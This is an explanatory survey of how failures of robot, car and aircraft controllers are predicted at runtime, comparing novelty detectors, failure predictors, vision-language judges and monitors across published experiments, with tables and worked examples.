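*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents an earlier method, FAIL-Detect, whose best version uses only the observations. It trains a network to transform observations from successful rollouts gradually into random noise that follows a bell curve around zero. The score of a new observation is the squared length of the noise vector z that it turns into:

s(o) = ‖z‖².

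With two-dimensional noise, familiar observations would score 2 on average, and fewer than 1 percent would score above 10. An unfamiliar observation can score much higher. The calculation takes at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an older method that samples 256 plans and checks whether they agree with the previous ones.

The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including hanging up a tool and passing a hammer from one arm to another. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot, with the tasks of folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create new conditions, they moved a simulated camera up by 10 centimetres during the task, crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white and grey cleaning towels with a green one. Balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was about 76 percent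 in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. But these averages use whichever of several scoring methods did best in each case, and no single method was always best.

Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with FAIL-Detect's best score on five other tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. They caused failures by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting shape of the rope.

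| Task | FIPER: balanced accuracy | FAIL-Detect: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes | 66% | 67% |
| Stacking three blocks | 73% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | 71% | 55% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 85% | 65% |
| Pushing a chair | 96% | 92% |
| Average | 78% | 69% |

FIPER also warned slightly earlier, on average after 30 percent of the time allowed for the task, compared with 35 percent for FAIL-Detect. However, Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and type of limit based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

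FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but also raised false alarms in 35 percent of successes. If 5 of every 100 attempts fail, it would give about 5 correct warnings and 33 false ones. Conformal prediction can cap the false alarm rate in familiar conditions, but FIPER got its best results with the simpler limits, which have no such guarantee. With conformal limits that also vary over time, the false alarm rate fell to 16 percent, but FIPER caught only 72 percent of failures, and the average alarm came almost halfway through the allowed time.

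Requiring both signals was important for avoiding false alarms. When either one could trigger an alarm, with the same simple limits, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95 percent of successes.

FAIL-Detect had a similar problem with false alarms on the real robot. In new conditions, limits set from rollouts in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success as a failure. The researchers argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That is reasonable if smooth movement matters for the task, but it changes the failure criterion after the test. Setting new limits from successes in the new conditions helped, but a robot entering an unfamiliar room has no such successes yet.

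### What a steering network responds to

Similar methods for cars are older. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes SelfOracle as a novelty detector that learns to reconstruct camera images from ordinary driving and flags those it reconstructs badly.

Stocco and colleagues point out that this method examines only the image, and so can miss errors caused by a badly trained controller. Their own detector, ThirdEye, works with attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the controller. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the map is the derivative

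h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x,

which ThirdEye averages over 20 copies of the image with added noise. In normal driving, the map highlights the edges of the lane. Before a failure, more of the highlighted area may lie in the background. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next, and warns if the change exceeds a limit that about 5 percent of ordinary driving would also exceed.

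The tests used a steering network in a driving simulator, and a failure meant that the car left the road. This version of ThirdEye predicted 98 percent of failures three seconds ahead, or about 40 metres at the car's constant 30 miles an hour. SelfOracle predicted 75 percent. Only 44 percent of ThirdEye's warnings were correct, even though failures were common in these tests, with 349 in 71 laps. That share would be much lower in ordinary driving, where failures are rarer.

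About two thirds of the failures came from networks that Stocco and colleagues had deliberately trained badly and then tested in normal sunny conditions. Three seconds before these failures, ThirdEye caught all of them and SelfOracle caught only 54 percent. One second before, SelfOracle caught 97 percent, perhaps because the car was already off its usual line and the view had become unusual.

### Novelty without failure

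A detector trained on successes can be very sensitive and still give little information about failure. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) show this with an experiment on landing aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a network to find the runway in images generated with Google Earth, and counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place. They then compared several monitors that could reject an image or the network's answer.

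The novelty monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are). It learns the usual range of each property from the training images and rejects any image with a value outside its range. It runs before the runway detector and does not depend on it.

Their model-error monitor reads the detector's last internal layer before the output. During training, the researchers collected this layer's values for correct detections, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside every box. For example, if a group's two values range from 2 to 5 and from 1 to 3, its box contains a detection with values of 4 and 2 but not one with values of 4 and 6. The monitor is meant to catch model errors, but it was trained without any and instead detects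 when the controller's internal activity is unfamiliar.

The ordinary test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways, and the detector was wrong on 20 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the same images, in 15 combinations of type and strength. The rates below are calculated from the safety gain and availability cost they reported. The rates for altered images are averages over the 15 combinations.

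| Monitor | Ordinary images: errors caught | Ordinary images: correct answers rejected | Altered images: errors caught | Altered images: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 20% | 19% | 82% | 71% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% | 19% | 17% |

On ordinary images, the novelty monitor was barely better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. The model-error monitor caught as many errors while needlessly rejecting fewer than half as many images. On altered images, the novelty monitor caught most of the errors and the model-error monitor added little. Using both monitors caught only about three percentage points more of the errors than the novelty monitor alone.

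But the novelty monitor did this mainly by rejecting almost everything. In 6 of the 15 combinations, it rejected at least 99 percent of the images. Rejecting that many makes sense for the strongest noise, where the detector was wrong 82 percent of the time. In medium fog, though, the detector was still right on 74 percent of images. The monitor could recognise the fog, but it rejected 79 percent of the detector's correct answers and 76 percent of its wrong ones, so it could not tell which foggy images would cause an error.

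Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such disturbances are rare. Whether it is acceptable also depends on what happens after a rejection. A false rejection in fog does little harm if a pilot can easily take over, but an aircraft without a pilot may have no good alternative. The four image properties are also deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated novelty monitor might reject fewer harmless images.

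### The limits of novelty detection

How good could novelty detection become? In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied this mathematically. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the work. Novelty detection counts as learnable if some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number n of familiar training examples grows:

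E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0.

S is the training set, A(S) is the detector the algorithm builds from it, and R is a detector's average loss on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. The term inf R(h) is the lowest loss any detector of the chosen type could reach. The same ε(n) must hold for every mixture the engineers want to allow for.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can, in general, learn the best detector of novel inputs if the two kinds may overlap. For example, suppose that 10 percent of familiar images show fog. If novel images never show fog, the best detector accepts foggy images. If instead half of all images are novel and every novel image shows fog, about 91 percent of foggy images are novel, and the best detector flags them. The training images are the same in both cases, so the algorithm builds the same detector,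 which must be wrong in one of them no matter how many familiar images it is trained on.

Even when familiar and novel inputs are completely separate, novelty detection is not always learnable. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, it is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. That condition is little practical reassurance for digital images. They meet it because each pixel has a limited number of values, but even a 10-by-10-pixel grey image with 256 shades per pixel has 256¹⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 241 digits.

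Fang and colleagues do show that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, known as non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this definition allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Engineers may therefore still not know whether they have collected enough data for their own case.

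All these results concern novelty, and even a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect failure detector.

### Searching a simulator

Engineers can also run the controller in a simulator to look for failures before they happen. An early example is *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2019 study of OpenPilot. The study started with a model of ordinary traffic and used adaptive importance sampling, which gradually shifts the simulated drives towards more dangerous ones.

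Suppose a situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the search, and E(x) is 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise. After n simulated drives, the estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If a near-collision happens in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary drives, collecting 100 examples takes about a million random drives. A search that raises the rate to 1 in 10 needs only 1,000 drives. Giving each example an average weight of 0.001 then recovers the original rate, since 100/1,000 × 0.001 is 1 in 10,000. The search therefore produces training examples for a failure predictor and estimates how common each one is in the assumed traffic.

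Stocco and colleagues used a simpler method to get failures for testing ThirdEye. They increased rain, fog and snow in ten steps each and had the car drive one lap at each step. They also tested controllers with deliberate training faults, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate. These controllers failed even on sunny roads, so they provided failures that weren't caused by bad weather. But failures depend on the controller, so a predictor trained on the errors of a deliberately faulty controller may learn little about the one engineers want to use.

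In much of the work on robot arms from 2025 and 2026, researchers deliberately create specific failures instead of searching for them. Rajaprakash and colleagues took an approach between these two, using altered copies of tasks in which they chose the changes but not whether the robot would fail.

### Turning successes into failures

AHA, a vision-language model that detects robot failures, learned from successful movements that its developers had disturbed in the RLBench simulator. Pacaud and colleagues extended this idea to real recordings for their model, Guardian. They produced more than 36,000 examples, about half of them failures, and used about 31,000 for training.

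In the simulator, the researchers changed one step of a successful attempt so that the gripper failed to close, closed slightly to one side of the object, picked up the wrong object, or put the right one in the wrong place. Real recordings are harder to change because the movement has already happened, and the researchers did not trust image-editing models to produce physically realistic results. They changed the instruction instead. For example, if a recording shows a robot putting a spoon in a bowl, changing "in the bowl" to "beside the bowl" turns the success into a failure. They also replaced the final image with the first one, so that nothing appeared to have happened.

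Guardian also checks plans before the robot moves. To make examples of faulty plans, the researchers took correct plans and removed a step, changed the order of steps, added a contradiction, or named the wrong object or destination.

The mixture of simulated and real examples made a large difference. The table gives accuracy on three collections of real recordings, averaged over plans and movements where a collection has both.

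| Training examples | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original vision-language model) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on simulated failures alone improved the model's results on one collection and worsened them on the other two. AHA, which also learned only from simulation, recognised failed movements on RoboFail with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for Guardian. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 80 percent without special training.

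Pacaud and colleagues then had Guardian check a real robot arm after every step, with up to three retries. The robot put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half of the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working.

| Checker | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Original vision-language model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
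| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Guardian more than quadrupled the robot's success rate in the disturbed attempts. The original model helped in those attempts too, but it made the robot perform worse when nobody interfered, probably because its false alarms led to unnecessary retries. Checking after a step works well if the robot has dropped a cup it can pick up again, but doesn't help if the cup has broken. The most accurate version of Guardian averaged 4.3 seconds per check, although a slightly less accurate version took 0.7 seconds.

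### Recognising natural failures

Artificial failures may contain clues that natural ones lack. For example, a model trained on recordings in which the final image is a copy of the first may learn to look for identical images instead of an unfinished task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) therefore brings together 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, while a robot was following its controller or a human operator. The others were staged or edited, or came from a source that did not document their origin.

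They asked 13 vision-language models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. Guardian scored 63 percent, almost exactly the same as the model it was built from. Without the two sources that Pacaud and colleagues had created, Guardian scored 60 percent and the original model 64 percent. The other four models trained specifically on failures also did no better than the models they were built from, and three did clearly worse. The comparison did not include AHA.

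The results for individual sources suggest that natural failures are harder to recognise. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 73 percent on the six real-robot sources with natural failures, and about 80 percent on four with staged or edited ones. Guardian averaged 57 and 69 percent on the same two groups. The sources also differ in their tasks, so the origin of the failures may explain only part of the gap. No model scored above 60 percent on the hardest source, which contained assembly work, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching.

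Gemma-4-31B-it, whose written reasoning the researchers could inspect, tended to report success when the images were unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as visible inside the bowl. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by about two percentage points, so part of the problem is that the evidence is small in the full video.

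The earlier scores of some special-purpose models were also less impressive than they seemed. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of about 81 percent, but 80 percent of the attempts in that test set were failures. On a balanced selection from the same source, it labeled 58 of 60 attempts as failures. A model that labels almost every attempt a failure can score well on the original test set even though its accuracy is close to chance on a balanced one.

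Navasardyan and colleagues tested judgments of completed attempts, which should be easier than predicting failures. But mistaken judgments can still harm a failure predictor if engineers use the model to label its training data. When the model labels a failure as a success, the predictor learns to rate the steps leading up to it as safe.

### Failures that a simulator cannot produce

A simulator can only produce a failure if its designers have included the cause. If they let the rain, the time of day and a pedestrian's position vary, a search can find that the car fails to detect pedestrians on the left in heavy rain at dusk, even though nobody thought of that combination. Ten variables with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, far more than anyone could list. But if the simulation leaves out glare from wet asphalt, no search will find a failure caused by it.

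Each variable also needs a wide enough range. If the simulated pedestrians are all between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, the search will not reveal that the car fails to detect small children. The simulator must also reproduce the effect that causes the error, such as a depth sensor's wrong distance readings for a glass door. Finally, the failure criterion has to include the kind of failure being sought. In the simulator that Stocco and colleagues used, a failure meant leaving the road, so a car that stayed on the road but drove dangerously would not have counted.

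The landing study had such a limit. Its image generator could not produce bad weather, so Dario and colleagues added fog to finished images. This tests the runway detector on hazy pictures but not, for example, on the reflection of runway lights in real fog. Guardian's examples are limited in the same way. Pacaud and colleagues compared their types of failure with 276 failures of a robot controller and found a similar distribution, which is good evidence that they had chosen sensible types. But those 276 failures came from the same simulator, so the comparison could not show what the simulator left out.

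A search can also return failures caused by errors in the simulator, such as a car that briefly passes through a wall, because the optimiser looks for any situation in which the controller fails. Weighting each failure by its probability in ordinary traffic does not remove these errors, because even a likely situation can be simulated with unrealistic images or physics. Someone has to check a sample of the failures against real recordings, which is hardest for failures that have never happened in reality.

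### Combining detectors

A failure predictor and a novelty detector tend to miss different failures, so using both seems sensible. How well this works depends on how engineers combine the alarms. In the invented example below, the failure predictor is good at catching failures with recorded causes but poor at catching new ones, while the novelty detector catches half of each kind. The last two rows assume that the predictor and the detector make their errors independently.

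| Alarm rule | Recorded causes caught | New causes caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor alone | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Novelty detector alone | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Either one | 90% | 55% | 14.5% |
| Both together | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |

Requiring both alarms almost eliminates false positives, but it also misses most of the new failures that the novelty detector was added to catch. FIPER can require two alarms because both of its signals come from successes, so neither depends on a record of past failures. Its results therefore do not support applying the same rule to a failure predictor paired with a novelty detector.

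If either alarm can trigger action, the car or robot can respond differently to each. It might slow down for an unfamiliar scene, because most of those alarms will be false, and stop only when the failure predictor estimates a high risk.

The landing study offers some evidence that different monitors catch different errors, though none of its monitors had learned from recorded errors. On ordinary images, the novelty and model-error monitors each caught 20 percent of errors and together caught 35 percent, so they mostly caught different ones. Together they also rejected 25 percent of correct answers. Adding a third monitor, which checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended limits, raised these figures to 48 percent of errors caught and 39 percent of correct answers rejected.

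Combining similar detectors may help less. In FailBench, a majority vote among the three best vision-language models scored 78 percent, while the best single model scored 76 percent in the same test. The vote took about three times as much computation.

Kuhn's experiment with street images comes closest to a direct test. Averaging the failure predictor's output with that of a deep ensemble, which needs no error records, gave a better overall score than either method alone. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images. To test whether the combination also helps with unrecorded failures, researchers would have to leave every failure with a particular cause out of the predictor's training data.

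## What happens to the predictor when the controller improves?

A failure predictor is trained on the errors of one version of a controller, and engineers keep replacing that version. They often retrain the controller on the failures their fleet has recorded, which are also the failures the predictor learned from. Retraining changes the true risk on each input, whereas a new environment changes which inputs the controller meets. A junction that used to cause takeovers may become harmless, so the predictor's warning there becomes a false alarm. Another junction may become dangerous even though the predictor's training data contains no failures there.

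The failures that get past the predictor depend on two rates:

undetected failures = failure rate × miss rate.

Suppose a car's controller fails 100 times per million kilometres. Eighty of these failures happen in glare, where the predictor misses 10 percent of them, and 20 happen at unusual roadworks, where it misses 90 percent. The table compares this car with two possible results of retraining.

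| Controller | Glare failures | Roadworks failures | All failures | Undetected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 20 | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Retrained, result A | 5 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Retrained, result B | 5 | 30 | 35 | 27.5 | 79% |

In result A, the miss rate almost triples, but the car is safer because undetected failures fall from 26 to 14. In result B, the controller fails about a third as often as before, yet slightly more failures go undetected. Undetected failures increase whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If the predictor's miss rate for each kind of failure stays the same, retraining can increase them only if a kind of failure that the predictor often misses becomes more common, as roadworks failures do in result B.

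### A safer controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. They wanted to test a tempting shortcut. Monitor coverage is the share of a controller's dangerous situations that its monitor catches and makes safe. If coverage were constant, engineers could measure it once and then estimate the safety of every later version without testing the controller and monitor together:

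crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage).

The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Terrosi and colleagues saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked hard if the car was running out of stopping distance.

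Each version of the controller attempted the same 2,400 trips, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. The researchers then replayed the recorded driving with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Without that restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough to avoid the hazard by luck, which would have counted as a success for the monitor.

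| Training stage | Ordinary traffic: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
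| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitored car became safer between stages 1 and 5 even though coverage fell, but it became less safe between stages 2 and 5. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 controller crashed 26 percent less often than the stage 2 controller when driving alone, but 18 percent more often with the monitor. The monitored car crashed more often at stage 5 than at stage 2 at all four traffic levels, although the difference in ordinary traffic was too small to be meaningful. On average, it had 0.154 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed at its stage 2 level would have predicted 0.107 for stage 5, which is 39 percent too low.

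The monitor made every version of the car safer. Terrosi and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the kinds of crash that remained, since the controller had learned to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor used to help. That explains a higher miss rate, but unprevented crashes per kilometre also rose, so the stage 5 controller must have got into some of the hard situations more often. This may be partly because each trip ended at the first crash, so a better controller drove further and got to parts of the routes that its predecessor never reached.

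The car also drove very badly. Even at stage 5, it crashed every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. All five stages came from one training run, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming how common it is. The replay also did not account for any harm from false alarms. The monitor raised one in 0.4 to 1 percent of time steps, depending on the stage and the traffic, which at ten steps a second is two to six a minute.

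### A cube hidden by the rim of a tray

A more recent experiment shows in detail how the mixture of failures changes. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm try to put a 4-centimetre cube into a tray. A vision-language model, kept the same throughout the experiment, looked at the final image from a low camera in front of the tray and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

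One common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still holds the cube above the floor of the tray. The tray's front wall hides the gap under the cube from the camera unless the bottom of the cube is higher than the rim, which is 2 centimetres above the floor. A hover below the rim therefore looks much like a success in the image. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

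The robot's controller was a script with adjustable settings, such as the height at which to release the cube. In each training round, the robot made 100 attempts, and the researchers fitted the settings to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The judge's verdicts did not affect training. For comparison, the researchers left one version of the controller untrained and refitted another to all its attempts, including failures. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

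| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on successes made the robot much better and cut undetected hovers by more than four fifths, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that still occurred, up from 31.1 to 50.0 percent. Guan and colleagues call this "coverage shift", meaning that learning changes which failures reach a fixed judge.

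The change in height accounts for nearly all of the rise. With the untrained controller, the judge accepted about 86 percent of hovers below the rim and 6 percent of those above it. Applying these rates to the trained controller's hovers gives

0.526 × 0.86 + 0.474 × 0.06 ≈ 0.48,

close to the 50 percent observed. So the judge treated each kind of hover much as before, but met more of the deceptive kind.

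Improvement explains only part of the rise in the miss rate. Refitting the controller to all attempts raised the miss rate by 10.3 points even though the success rate did not change. Refitting to successes alone added another 8.6 points (95 percent interval 1.4 to 15.8). A likely reason is that the untrained controller picked heights evenly between 4 and 50 millimetres, whereas the fitted settings followed a curve that favours low heights. Even a perfect fit of that curve raises the share of target heights below 20 millimetres from 35 to 41 percent. Refitting to all attempts also made things worse overall, since undetected hovers rose from 5.0 to 7.2 percent of attempts with no gain in success.

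The hovers that remained after training may be due in large part to the software. It capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98 percent, and training on successes always reached that cap. This left a 2 percent chance of not releasing the cube, close to the 1.8 percent of attempts that ended in a hover. Attempts with and without a release also used the same height setting, so as the robot learned to place the cube lower, it hovered lower too. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a neural-network controller could lack this link between placing height and hovering height. The main result also comes from one judge, one task, one camera and only 175 hovers by the trained controller.

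### Would a failure predictor age in the same way?

One of these monitors was a lidar-based braking rule, and the other was a general-purpose model that judged finished attempts. Neither had learned from the controller's past failures, so applying their lesson to failure predictors is an inference.

There are reasons to expect a predictor to become outdated faster than the braking rule or the judge. It is best at predicting failures that were common in the old controller, which are the ones engineers are most likely to fix. The braking rule and the judge also relied on external observations, from a lidar and a camera, whereas many predictors read the controller's internal activity. Retraining can change what that activity means, even on tasks where the controller behaves as before.

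An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a failure predictor mainly on weak controllers and used it to find the failures of a strong one, both for a simulated racing car and for a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, far too rarely to train a predictor, but earlier versions had fallen often. The researchers recorded the starting position, stage of training and outcome of each training attempt, then trained a network to estimate the chance of failure from the position and stage.

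They then sampled many starting positions and ran the finished controller from the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this found a failure after 5 attempts with the car and 33 with the humanoid. Random testing needed 198 times as many attempts with the car and 3,100 times as many with the humanoid.

The method works if the risk splits roughly into two factors,

P(failure | x, version) ≈ g(x) × h(version),

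where g is the difficulty of the situation and h the weakness of the controller. Retraining then lowers every risk by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the predictor's AUROC should hold up even though its probabilities are too high. In the invented example of glare and roadworks, the risk does not split in this way, because retraining nearly eliminates one kind of failure and leaves most of the other. Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient if the new controller's failures look nothing like the old ones. They also searched for failures before deployment, which is easier than warning of most failures in use, because a search can succeed by finding just one.

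The researchers also reran the old failures directly. None of the few usable car failures made the finished controller fail. One of the five humanoids succeeded on every old failure but still fell from other positions. A test set made only of past failures can therefore make a controller appear to have no weaknesses left when it still does.

### Outcomes that a warning hides

To test or retrain a predictor, engineers need to know when the new controller fails. Acting on warnings removes much of that information, because after a takeover engineers can't observe what the controller would have done.

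Suppose a predictor gives 100 warnings, and the controller would have failed in 20 of those cases. Humans take over every time and prevent all 20 failures. The log now contains 100 warnings and no failures, so the predictor looks useless. If engineers record the cases as successes and retrain the predictor on them, it learns to stop warning, and the failures return. If they instead record every takeover as a failure, the 80 false alarms count as correct predictions. This problem adds to the biases that disengagement records have even without a predictor.

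The same problem occurs in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure stays up, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the effect of such treatments on a published hospital model. The measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model's true ability had not changed, which could lead a hospital to replace a model that works.

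Some robot systems use human judgement as the label. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which retrains both the robots' controller and its failure predictor after each round of use. It labels the stretch of recording before a human intervention as a failure. Humans watch everything in the first round, but afterwards only when the system alerts them. They can decline to intervene, so false alarms can be corrected. But when the system doesn't anticipate a failure, no one intervenes, and the failure doesn't get this label.

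### Recovering the hidden outcomes

Simulation can fill in some of the missing outcomes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, does this. After a disengagement, engineers simulate what the driving software would have done in the next few seconds, using the car's last position and speed and the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user, a second model estimates how that person would have braked or swerved.

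In 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with a safety driver in 2019, 29 disengagements led to contact in simulation, and more than 99.9 percent did not. These figures imply more than 29,000 disengagements, so a predictor trained to treat each one as a failure would have learned mostly from harmless events. The share that led to contact is far below the one in five quoted earlier for manual disengagements, probably because Waymo counted every switch to manual driving, and few of those had anything to do with safety.

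Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was driving at the time to simulate the disengagements. They explain that a newer version would have given misleading results because it had benefited from lessons learned in those disengagements. Both versions are useful for testing a failure predictor, since the old one shows whether a warning was right and the new one shows whether it would still be right today. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, because people's reactions are hard to model and each simulation produced only one possible reaction.

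In a simulator, researchers can return a robot arm to the exact moment of an alarm and try several responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESCUE* with 66 failures of a vision-language-action policy. In 14 of them, the robot passed through at least one state from which it could have recovered by carrying on. With a scripted recovery movement as a second option, the number rose to 34. So a recorded failure does not prove that the robot was bound to fail from every earlier state.

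Without a good simulator, engineers can ignore a random share of warnings and let the robot continue. If a robot ignores 10 percent of 1,000 warnings and 20 of those 100 attempts fail, then about 200 of the 1,000 attempts would have failed if none had been stopped. In training, each attempt that continued counts ten times, to represent itself and the nine that were stopped. The choice must be random because an operator who ignores only the warnings that look harmless will conclude that most warnings are false. The 20 real failures may be acceptable when a robot is folding towels, but not when a car is approaching a pedestrian. A car could still ignore warnings at random on a test track, or when the likely failure is only a missed turn.

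Warnings do not help when the predictor misses a failure and nobody notices. To find such failures, engineers need test cases with known outcomes, including some that only just fail. Guan and colleagues first tested their judge on hovers about 2.6 and 4.6 centimetres above the floor of the tray. It rejected all of them from the front camera, so it appeared to have no weakness from that angle. Lowering the cube by a centimetre or two exposed the problem. A camera directly above the tray would also have helped, since the judge accepted none of the same 160 low hovers from there. But an extra camera can also mislead engineers, since the judge accepted all 160 from an oblique angle.

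### Updating the predictor

Most failure predictors for robot arms stay fixed after training. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested one that learns from every attempt. It keeps most of its network and refits only the final layer, a list of weights θ that turns the network's internal description z of each moment into a risk score. Apart from a small stabilising term, the new weights minimise

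Σₖ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ · (average of (yₖ − θ·z)² over attempt k) + a‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here yₖ is 1 if attempt k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and e is the number of the latest attempt. The factor ρ, set to 0.999, makes older attempts count slightly less. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values θ₀, so a few outcomes cannot override what the predictor learned before deployment.

The alarm threshold moves only after successful attempts, because only then can an alarm be false. With a target of 10 percent false alarms, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a success with no alarm. These changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm. In simulation, moving the threshold after failures too reduced the share of failures caught by the end of the attempt from 94 percent to 29 percent.

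The method was tested on 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms running four vision-language-action policies. Partway through, the recordings switched to another task or another version of the policy, with no signal to the predictor. The table gives the average AUROC after the switch.

| Predictor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.536 |
| Trained from scratch on the new attempts | 0.613 |
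| Retrained on all past attempts, every 20 attempts | 0.625 |
| Final layer refitted after every attempt | 0.656 |

After the switch, the fixed predictor did little better than guessing. The updated predictor was no better in the first ten attempts (both scored 0.53), but by attempts 21 to 30 it scored 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the fixed one. Before the switch, the updated predictor scored lower than the fixed one (0.56 compared with 0.62), so updating on a few noisy outcomes apparently makes predictions worse when the controller has not changed.

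These results are the closest available to a test of retraining, but most switches changed the task and the policy's weights together. Only one of the four policies had two versions for the same task, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fixed predictor's weakness came from the new weights. For one policy, π0, the fixed predictor's score was already low before the switch, at 0.58, so it had little room to drop, and it was the same afterward.

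Jadhav and colleagues also examined the effect of hiding some outcomes from the predictor. In simulation, they stopped a random half of the attempts that set off an alarm and withheld those outcomes. The predictor's AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in every set of tests, so the half allowed to continue provided enough information. On the real recordings, withholding half of all outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.06, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by about 0.04.

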